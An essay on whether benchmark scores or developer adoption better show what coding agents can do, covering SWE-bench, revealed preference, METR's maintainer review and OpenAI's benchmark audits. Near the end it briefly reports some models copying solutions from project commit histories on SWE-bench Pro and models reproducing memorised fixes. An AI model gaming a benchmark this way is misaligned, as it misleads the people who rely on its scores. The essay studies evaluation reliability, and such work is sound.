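# Developer Adoption and Benchmark Scores as Evidence of What Coding Agents Can Do

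## Coding agents, benchmark scores and records of use

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a codebase, edit files and run commands until it has finished a task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and GitHub's Copilot agent. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. A developer can give an agent a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding an option, and come back to a finished change.

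The evidence of how good coding agents are comes from benchmark scores and records of use. To produce a benchmark score, researchers give an agent a fixed set of programming tasks and report the share that an automatic grader passes. Records of use show whether working developers adopt the agents, how often they use them, and whether they are still using them months later.

### What an agent does in a session

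*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles a developer's request. The program combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the folder it is working in, and sends all of this to the model as a prompt. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the developer, which ends the turn. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

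Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example. When a developer tells the agent to fix the failing tests in a project, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to see whether the edit worked. The developer can interrupt at any point.

In a team, the work usually ends in a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that a maintainer (a developer with the authority to accept changes) merges or sends back. On GitHub, a developer can assign Copilot an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The agent opens a draft pull request, pushes changes to it while working, logs its main steps and requests a review when it finishes. If the reviewer wants something different, a comment on the pull request starts another session. A person therefore reviews the agent's output before it becomes part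 of the software, so using the agent takes some of that person's time.

### The model and the harness

Most of what the last few paragraphs describe is ordinary software wrapped around the model. This software is called the harness, though many researchers call it a scaffold. It supplies the tools and instructions, runs the loop, and selects what to drop when the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each supply a harness, and the model is a separate component that users can often swap for another.

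Harnesses vary widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source ones and found that some give the model no tools it can call for itself, while one offers 37 kinds of action. Some follow a fixed sequence of stages, and others search through a tree of candidate repairs. The choice of harness can change a model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of tasks in an early harness and 28.3% of the same set in a better one.

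A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. To compare language models, SWE-bench also runs every model in the same deliberately plain harness, which provides a command line and little else, and presents the results separately from its full leaderboard of complete systems. This is a fair way to compare models, though few developers work in so bare a setup. The same caution applies to records of use, since a developer who switches products may keep the model and change only the harness.

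### One benchmark task, from issue to grade

Most later tests of coding agents are modeled on *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should). They then ran the tests before and after each repair and removed every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human repair changes about 33 of them.

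Some of these tasks turned out to be unfair. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of them, with three people checking each task for vague issue text and for tests that would reject a valid solution. A task was removed if any one of the three raised a serious objection. The screening produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten within an hour. Despite the screening, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys the benchmark's successors, which add other languages, images and longer tasks.

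One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library that does algebra with symbols. In an issue a few lines long, a user describes passing the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to a function named `kernS` and getting an error because the program had used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The agent receives the issue and the whole SymPy codebase as it stood before the repair. It has to find the function, which is easy here because the issue includes the line that imports it, and then work out what went wrong.

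The bug is in `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression while trying to stop SymPy from multiplying out the brackets. The function looks for a multiplication or minus sign directly in front of a bracket and puts a space there as a marker. If it finds any such signs, it generates an unused name, stores it in `kern`, and replaces each marker with that name. The older SymPy source then runs `hit = kern in s` to check whether the name occurs in the text. But `(2*x)/(x-1)` has a division sign in front of its second bracket, so the function places no marker and never assigns `kern`, and the check fails. The current SymPy source fixes this with one extra branch that sets `hit` to false when there are no markers.

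The agent submits its own version of the repair as a patch, a file listing the lines to change. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* (where "harness" means the grader, not the software around the model), the grader sets up a clean copy of the project in an isolated environment, applies the patch and runs the tests. Two groups of tests determine the result. The first contains tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it. Here, that is a new test, hidden from the agent, which asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The second contains tests that already passed before the repair and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so an empty patch or one that will not apply is a failure. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

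OpenAI's annotators gave this task their best marks for the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the test. A faulty patch could still pass. If an agent had patched `kernS` by giving `kern` the default value `_`, the error would disappear and the new test would pass. But the function would replace any variable that a user had named `_` with the number 1 in expressions like the one in the issue. The new test doesn't check for this, though a maintainer might well notice it when reading the patch.

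### Records of use

No single dataset records how developers use coding agents. There are several partial ones, and each of them counts a different thing.

Surveys are the most familiar record of use. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow asks programmers whether they use AI agents at work daily, weekly, or monthly or less often (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). Respondents are volunteers, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, notes that the general question about AI changed in 2026, from use in the respondent's "development process" to use in their "role at work". Such a change in wording can account for part of a jump between two years.

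Commit signatures are marks that agents leave in a project's history. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message attached, and Claude Code by default adds a line to the message naming itself as co-author. Copilot's agent works on a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. Researchers can count these marks across millions of public projects without surveying developers. But developers can turn off the co-author line, so a commit without one may still be an agent's work. Outsiders also cannot see the private code that most companies write.

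Token counts measure computation, so they are a poor guide to the number of tasks. A token is a small piece of text, the unit in which a model reads and writes. Providers commonly bill by the token for access through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. Codex resends the conversation so far at every step, so if each step adds about the same amount of text, a 20-step session sends nearly four times as many tokens as a 10-step session. Providers can reuse some of the earlier computation, which lowers the cost, but the resent tokens still add to the raw count. Rombaut cites work by Fan and colleagues in which failed attempts consumed up to four times the resources of successful ones, so heavy token use can reflect an agent's failures as well as its popularity.

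A subscription shows that somebody paid for a tool, but the payer isn't always the user. GitHub sells its agent to both individuals and businesses, according to its announcement *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025), and a company can buy a seat for an employee who never uses it.

Session logs are the most detailed source but the hardest to get. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a plain file on the developer's machine. A researcher can see from this file what the developer asked for, how often they stepped in and whether the tests passed at the end. But the developer has to agree to share it, and people who agree may not be typical. What happened to the code afterwards is usually recorded elsewhere.

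These sources also differ in what they mean by a user. Depending on the dataset, a user may be someone who tried a tool once, opens it every week, has made it their main tool, or is still using it six months later. DevClass' *Huge developer survey shows which AI assistants are most adopted* compares answers to two questions from a survey by JetBrains, a company that makes programming software. One asked which AI tools developers had used or tried, and the other asked which they actually used. DevClass treated the ratio as a rough sign of usefulness, complicated by price. More recently, JetBrains (2026) divided the share of developers who call a tool their most-used one by the share who use it at work, and called the result a conversion rate.

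Both figures in that rate come from the same moment, so it does not measure retention, the share of a tool's users who are still using it after a set time. A tool that gained many enthusiastic users last month but lost all of last year's users could still have an excellent conversion rate. Measuring retention requires following the same people over time, which surveys that draw a fresh sample in each wave do not do. Developers may also use several competing tools at once, which is called multihoming, so a developer who takes up Codex may not have given up another tool.

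### Capability, usefulness and uplift

People often call a coding agent "good" when they could mean any of three things. Capability is what the agent can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Usefulness is whether a particular developer, with a particular codebase, budget and set of alternatives, is better off using the agent. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output or cuts the time a task takes.

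A little arithmetic shows how far they can come apart. Let *T* be the time a developer needs to do a task by hand, *c* the time it takes to instruct the agent and check its work, and *p* the probability that the work is acceptable. If it is not, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand after all. The expected time with the agent is then *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, and

uplift = *T* / (*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*).

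The agent saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent correctly fixes bugs like the one in `kernS` 95% of the time, and instructing it and checking its work takes 12 minutes. A newcomer to SymPy who would need an hour alone can expect to spend 15 minutes with the agent, an uplift of 4. The person who wrote the function would need 10 minutes alone and 12.5 with the agent, an uplift of 0.8, which is a slowdown. The agent's capability is equally high in both cases. Usefulness can also differ from uplift. The person who wrote the function may still hand the bug over because it is tedious, and the newcomer may refuse to use the agent because their employer forbids sending code to an outside company.

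The formula is crude because it assumes that checking catches every bad patch and ignores any other work the developer does while the agent runs. But it shows that a benchmark score estimates *p*, for the benchmark's tasks and by the grader's standard for an acceptable patch. The score does not measure *c*, and *T* varies between developers.

### Two simple answers

The question is when benchmark scores and developers' use of agents agree, when they disagree, and which is better evidence of what an agent can do in real work.

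One simple answer is that scores predict use. Developers want their issues resolved, SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues, and changing tools is fairly easy, so the agent that resolves more of them should attract more users. Brand and Denain give this view some support, writing that the benchmark tests the kind of skill that tools like Cursor and Claude Code require. If scores do predict use, data on use mostly confirm what the leaderboard showed some months earlier.

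The other view is that use is the better test. Anyone building an agent can study a public benchmark beforehand. A working developer brings tasks that nobody has seen, in code that may be private, and has to deal with the consequences of merging a bad patch. On this view, a developer's decision to keep paying for an agent is better evidence than any score. Economists call this kind of inference, from what people choose to what they value, revealed preference. But people also choose tools because of price, habit or an employer's contract, and they can be wrong about how much time a tool saves them. In the example above, the developer who wrote `kernS` would lose two and a half minutes on each bug and might never notice.

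## What a developer's choice can reveal about a tool

Revealed preference goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction that a good gives its buyer. Nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson complained that these explanations had become circular, since people were said to buy what gave them the most utility, and the proof was that they bought it. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice alone (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee instead, she has revealed a preference for tea, whatever goes on in her head. The theory requires only that she be consistent, which means never buying the coffee when she could afford the tea.

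*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how later economists showed that a stronger version of this modest requirement yields every prediction about demand that the rival theory of the day did. They also worked out how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. A company with such a function can predict what its customers will do at a new price without knowing why they do it. But anyone who wants to learn from developers' choices how good a coding agent is needs to know why the developers made those choices.

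The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1977 that the theory uses a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done, and describe what he actually does. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", Sen wrote in the passage, which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. A developer who opens Cursor every morning leaves the same usage record whether she finds it fast, finds it slow but pleasant, or thinks it a waste of time and uses it because her manager counts logins.

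Choices can also mislead us when they rest on mistaken beliefs. Beck takes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices badly. Consumer theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about their options. Some philosophers, including Thoma, still defend a version of Samuelson's view, partly because choices are most of the data economists have. That dispute is mainly about what economists should mean by "preference". Whichever side is right, if a developer chooses an agent because she wrongly believes it saves her an hour a day, we can learn something about her beliefs from that choice, but very little about the agent.

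### When a choice counts as evidence

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists circumstances in which people's choices are a poor guide to their real interests, including passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience and marketing. Its examples come mostly from saving and investment, but the list applies fairly well to software. A developer's choice of agent is evidence that the agent is good only if the prices are comparable and she has a real alternative, knows how the agent performs on her own work, and makes the choice herself rather than leaving it to her employer.

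If a software company installs an agent on every developer's machine, a high adoption figure may reflect one manager's decision, even if 5,000 people appear in the data as users. Defaults can greatly affect how many people take part in something. Beshears and colleagues studied four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up for themselves, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. A manager's decision to install an agent for everyone can still be well informed, since a company that has tried four agents side by side may know more about them than any of its developers.

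A rival that the employer forbids is not a real alternative, and neither is one that the developer has never heard of.

Developers learn what results a tool gives mostly by trying it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", which means informally judging a model on one's own prompts. Of the volunteers, 82% had done it, most often with tasks from their own work or by comparing answers side by side, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and probably like testing models more than most developers do.

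Such tests can show how well a tool suits one person's work, but the results can mislead anyone else. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote short coding problems from two benchmarks to suit imaginary users, and had language models judge the answers from each user's standpoint. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the presumably weaker GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons on the original prompts but in 77% on the personalized ones. With rewrites that did not personalize the prompts, the figure was 6%. Because the judges were models and each task was a single question, the experiment is better evidence that preferences can flip than of how often they do among working developers.

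Price can make a developer's choice a poor guide to quality. A developer who picks a cheap agent over an expensive one has not revealed which she thinks is better. Willingness to pay a high price doesn't prove that a product is better either. Beshears and colleagues point out that fees for funds tracking the same American share index differ by a factor of about ten, partly because of marketing. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, and only 43.5% said they would keep their plan. The question was hypothetical and concerned a chat assistant, but price evidently matters to many users.

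### The success rate at which an agent pays

Even when all of these conditions hold, adoption does not rise in step with capability. Under the uplift formula, an agent saves time on average only if its success rate exceeds *c*/*T*, the time for prompting and review divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a hypothetical task that takes 60 minutes by hand, the success rate must exceed 1 in 6 if prompting and review take 10 minutes, and 1 in 2 if they take 30.

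| Success rate (illustrative) | Expected time with 10 minutes of prompting and review | Expected time with 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 46 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 55% | 37 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 70% | 28 minutes | 48 minutes |

If a group of developers all need the 30 minutes and care only about time, an agent with a 40% success rate adds 6 minutes per task, so none of them uses it. At 55% it saves them 3 minutes, and they all use it. A further rise to 70% leaves adoption unchanged because nobody is left to adopt it. Yet each improvement cuts the expected time per task by 9 minutes. Someone who saw only the adoption figures would conclude that the agent had improved greatly and then stopped improving. If the developers needed only 10 minutes, all of them would already use the agent at 40%, so adoption would reflect neither improvement.

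Adoption can also jump without any change in the success rate. If a better display of the agent's changes cut prompting and review from 30 minutes to 20, the threshold would fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. The 40% agent would then become worth using, but its score on a benchmark that counts solved tasks would stay the same.

Real developers differ in how long they spend prompting and reviewing, which smooths the adoption curve. If these times were spread evenly between 10 and 50 minutes, adoption would be 35% at the first success rate in the table, 57.5% at the second and 80% at the third. How abruptly a tool spreads therefore depends partly on how similar its potential users are.

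Differences between developers could also make adoption useful as a measurement. If developers who need 30 minutes for prompting and review use the agent and those who need 40 do not, its success rate on their tasks should lie between 1 in 2 and 2 in 3. This is a decent estimate, but it requires knowing how long each group spends, and it assumes that the developers know the success rate and care only about time.

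Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. One that writes good tests but handles database changes badly is still worth using for the tests. A developer's use of an agent therefore shows at most that it meets her threshold on some kind of task. She will tend to keep the other kinds for herself, so the agent's success rate will be higher on the work she gives it than it would be on all her work.

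### Why market share cannot identify quality

The threshold example has one agent and the option of working by hand. With two competing agents, economists often use a logit model, which gives each option a utility and adds random differences in personal taste. If *d* is agent A's utility minus agent B's, A's share of users is

share of A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

Suppose, again for illustration, that A solves 10 percentage points more of developers' tasks than B and that this lead is worth one unit of utility. If everything else is equal, *d* is 1 and A gets 73% of users. B still gets 27% because some people like it better. Now suppose that B comes preinstalled or costs less, and that this advantage is worth 1.5 units. Then *d* is −0.5, and A's share falls to 38% even though it still solves more tasks.

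An analyst who sees only the 38% can infer only that *d* = −0.5. The same share would result if A's solve rate was 5 points lower than B's and the tools were otherwise equal, or if A's solve rate was 20 points higher and B had another advantage worth 2.5 units. Data on more users would make the 38% more precise but wouldn't help the analyst choose between these explanations.

A change in one of the ingredients while the others stay fixed would help. If B lost its default position and A's share rose from 38% to 73%, the default had been worth 1.5 units. A price change can show how much A's quality lead is worth in dollars. Suppose the agents compete on equal terms and A then raises its price by $10 a month. If its share falls from 73% to 62%, $10 is worth about half a unit, and the quality lead is worth about $20 a month. But with a default in place, the price change would only give the combined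 dollar value of quality and default. An outage or a ban is informative in another way, because it pushes people onto a rival that they might never have tried, and some of them will stay there when the old tool comes back.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,354 internet users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. When the researchers made Google users choose a default search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. When the two weeks were over and they could choose freely, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Many Google users had not known what Bing was like, so removing a default may reveal little about quality if people have never used the alternative.

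Allcott and colleagues also deliberately made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its ordinary search results. Those participants rated its quality lower, yet Bing's estimated share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The data were consistent with no change, but also with a fall of up to 9 points. Developers may react more strongly, since a bad patch can waste an afternoon while a bad search result wastes seconds. Still, the experiment suggests that people can notice a drop in quality and hardly change what they use.

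### Whether retention is better evidence than first use

A developer who installs an agent reveals what she expects from it. If she still uses it six months later, she has seen how it performs on her own work, which is the argument for giving retention more weight than trial. For example, suppose an agent must succeed at least half the time to be worth using but succeeds only 40% of the time. After ten tasks, a developer has a 37% chance of having seen five or more successes, so she could easily conclude that it is good enough. After 100 tasks, the chance of having seen at least 50 is about 3%.

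Beshears and colleagues argue for trusting the choices of experienced people. They cite evidence that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people with years of experience, and that paying a fee makes a cardholder a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. The early payments are mistakes that people learn to avoid. But they limit the argument to "stationary" environments, in which the options stay the same while people learn about them. Coding agents change every few months, so a developer who gave up on one in the spring may know little about the autumn version, and a loyal subscriber may have been won over by a model that the company has since replaced.

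Developers also get poorer feedback than cardholders, who see late fees on their bills. A developer who hands a bug to an agent never sees how long it would have taken her to fix by hand, so she can repeatedly misjudge the time saved without learning from it. In at least one randomized trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Experience should teach a developer how often an agent's patches work, but it may not correct her estimate of the time she saves.

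Developers may also keep a subscription out of inertia. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used American payment card records for ten popular subscription services, including entertainment and newspapers. When a card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details and so decide whether to renew. Cancellations jumped in those months. In a model that attributed the inertia to inattention, it raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200% across the services. Einav and colleagues excluded business cards and do not name the services, so the figures do not transfer directly to coding agents. They do show that people can keep paying for a subscription well after it stops being worth it to them. An employer's subscription may last longer still, since a developer who has stopped using the agent never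 sees the bill.

Inertia affects more than payments. In another part of their experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to make Bing their default search engine for two days and then left them alone. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. When asked why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Treating retention as a measure of satisfaction would count both groups as satisfied.

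Developers can stay with an agent because they have learned how to use it. Over several months, a developer learns how to phrase requests to a particular agent, writes standing instructions for it and gets to know its usual errors. She then spends less time prompting and reviewing, so the agent becomes more useful to her even if its success rate stays the same. A rival might suit her better after the same practice, but it will probably seem worse at first. Awan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this kind of attachment among chat users. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had used another tool first rated it 2.82. Habit may explain part of the gap, but people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have stopped using it before the survey, and people who had already tried another tool may be harder to please.

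Enjoyment is harder to classify, because it is a good reason to keep a tool. If a developer keeps giving an agent tedious bugs even when this takes somewhat longer, that is good evidence that the agent is useful in a broad sense, but not that it is quick or that its patches are sound.

On balance, retention is better evidence than first use when the developer pays for the tool herself, renews it actively and has seriously tried a rival. Leaving is often more informative than staying, because habit, lock-in and forgotten subscriptions all favor staying. A developer who gives up an agent she knows well for another at the same price has gone to the trouble of switching, and probably has a reason. People who keep several tools open can show their preferences with less effort. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of chat users had used two or more assistants in the previous six months. If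 developers do the same with coding agents, a log of which agent they open for which task would record a new choice each time, made with a known alternative readily available.

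## Benchmark passes checked by maintainers and auditors

Price, habit and an employer's contract can distort a developer's choice of agent. They don't affect benchmark scores, but those scores depend on a grader, which can pass a faulty patch that a careful maintainer would send back, as the `kernS` example showed. To find out how often this happens, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches that the SWE-bench Verified grader had passed, and published the results in March 2026.

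### METR's review by maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

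The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state before the repair. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written the patch, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed. The projects' automatic checks do not run on such old copies, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook a lack of new tests in a pull request, which favored the agents because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

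Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with what their project decided years ago. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 original human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way there. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The human patches all pass the automatic grader, so the grader's scores don't need adjusting.

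On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even allowing for noise. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. METR got very similar results when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge, so fussiness about final details does not explain the gap either.

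The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. By my simplified calculation, dividing by 55% instead of 68% would shrink the average gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 81% would widen it to about 30.

The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since that code is now in their projects. Recognizing them would have raised the baseline and lowered the agents' adjusted scores. The gap remains despite these limitations, but its exact size is uncertain.

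The maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 replaced many test failures with patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models. A developer can often fix a patch's style with one more instruction to the agent, but a patch that leaves the bug in place can reach users if the tests are the only check.

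METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the grader | Time horizon by the maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
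| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie with the oldest model. The individual figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR relies only on the general finding that horizons are much longer under the grader than under the maintainers.

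METR gave each agent one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR says better prompting might remove many of the quality problems, so it does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. It used one harness on one benchmark, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The study therefore shows how far a 2025 agent's first patch fell short of what its test score suggested. METR adds that this shortfall makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in its early-2025 trial.

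### Whether mergeable work has improved

METR's second finding is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's.

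The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, which also circulated as "Are LLM merge rates not getting better?", reanalyzed these figures and drew the much bolder conclusion that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the maintainers' scores over time: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It left out one language model's score at a time, fitted each description to the other scores, and used it to predict the missing one. The average squared error was lowest for no change (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the steady rise (0.0129).

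Five data points cannot support that. The typical misses are nearly the same, at about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, when calculated from the squared errors. With so few points, a flat line can predict better than a sloping one even when there is a real slope, because a slope fitted to four noisy scores may be badly off. The flat line also outperformed the late-2024 step that the post considers plausible, which suggests that the test had little chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

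Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the five models in *Are LLMs not getting better?* mix cheaper and more expensive tiers, that the list stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and that harnesses have also been improving. The post concedes that it has no data on anything after Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still makes a fair point that a rising test score does not by itself show that maintainers would merge more of the work.

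### OpenAI's two audits

METR took the benchmark's tasks as given, whereas OpenAI checked the tasks themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble with, but the faulty tasks still make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

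In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. One task involves a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single missing root in a function that solves equations, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three issues in that function. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

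Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark. The tasks come from popular public projects, so a model may have seen the issue and its solution in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to elicit memorized material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a Django fix, including line numbers, from only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the issue alone.

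None of this shows how many points of the models' scores come from memory. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination in the public leaderboard, reasoning that it should favor older pull requests. They found no detectable link between a pull request's age and how often the ten best entries solved the task. But the original SWE-bench dates from 2023, so those agents' models could have seen even its newest tasks.

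OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and harder tasks from Scale AI. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a climb that began before the recommendation. OpenAI audited this set too and withdrew its recommendation, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set is broken.

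OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits, so an outside check is welcome. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, reports that a separate audit of the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Strict tests and vague issues make agents look worse than they are by failing good work, while weak tests make them look better by passing incomplete work. OpenAI's engineers thought weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, but the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of the patches that counted as successes on the older SWE-bench tasks failed tests that the projects' developers had written.

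If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and passed none of the broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore requires passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could account for many of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory for some of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Still, the broken tasks can't explain all of the 57-point rise, since they make up only 30% of the set. The best models eight months earlier must have failed most of the sound tasks that the best models now pass, whether the newer models learned to solve them or found the answers elsewhere.

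Because the audits found narrow tests, the real gap may also be somewhat smaller than METR's 24 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that the grader had failed, but a narrow test can fail a valid patch. METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR had not chosen those patches at random, and with only 27 issues the true rate could be close to a fifth.

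### Why the top entries cannot be ranked

Even if every task were sound, the order at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would mean little. Liu and colleagues analyzed the published results as of July 2026 and found that the two leading entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguished between them.

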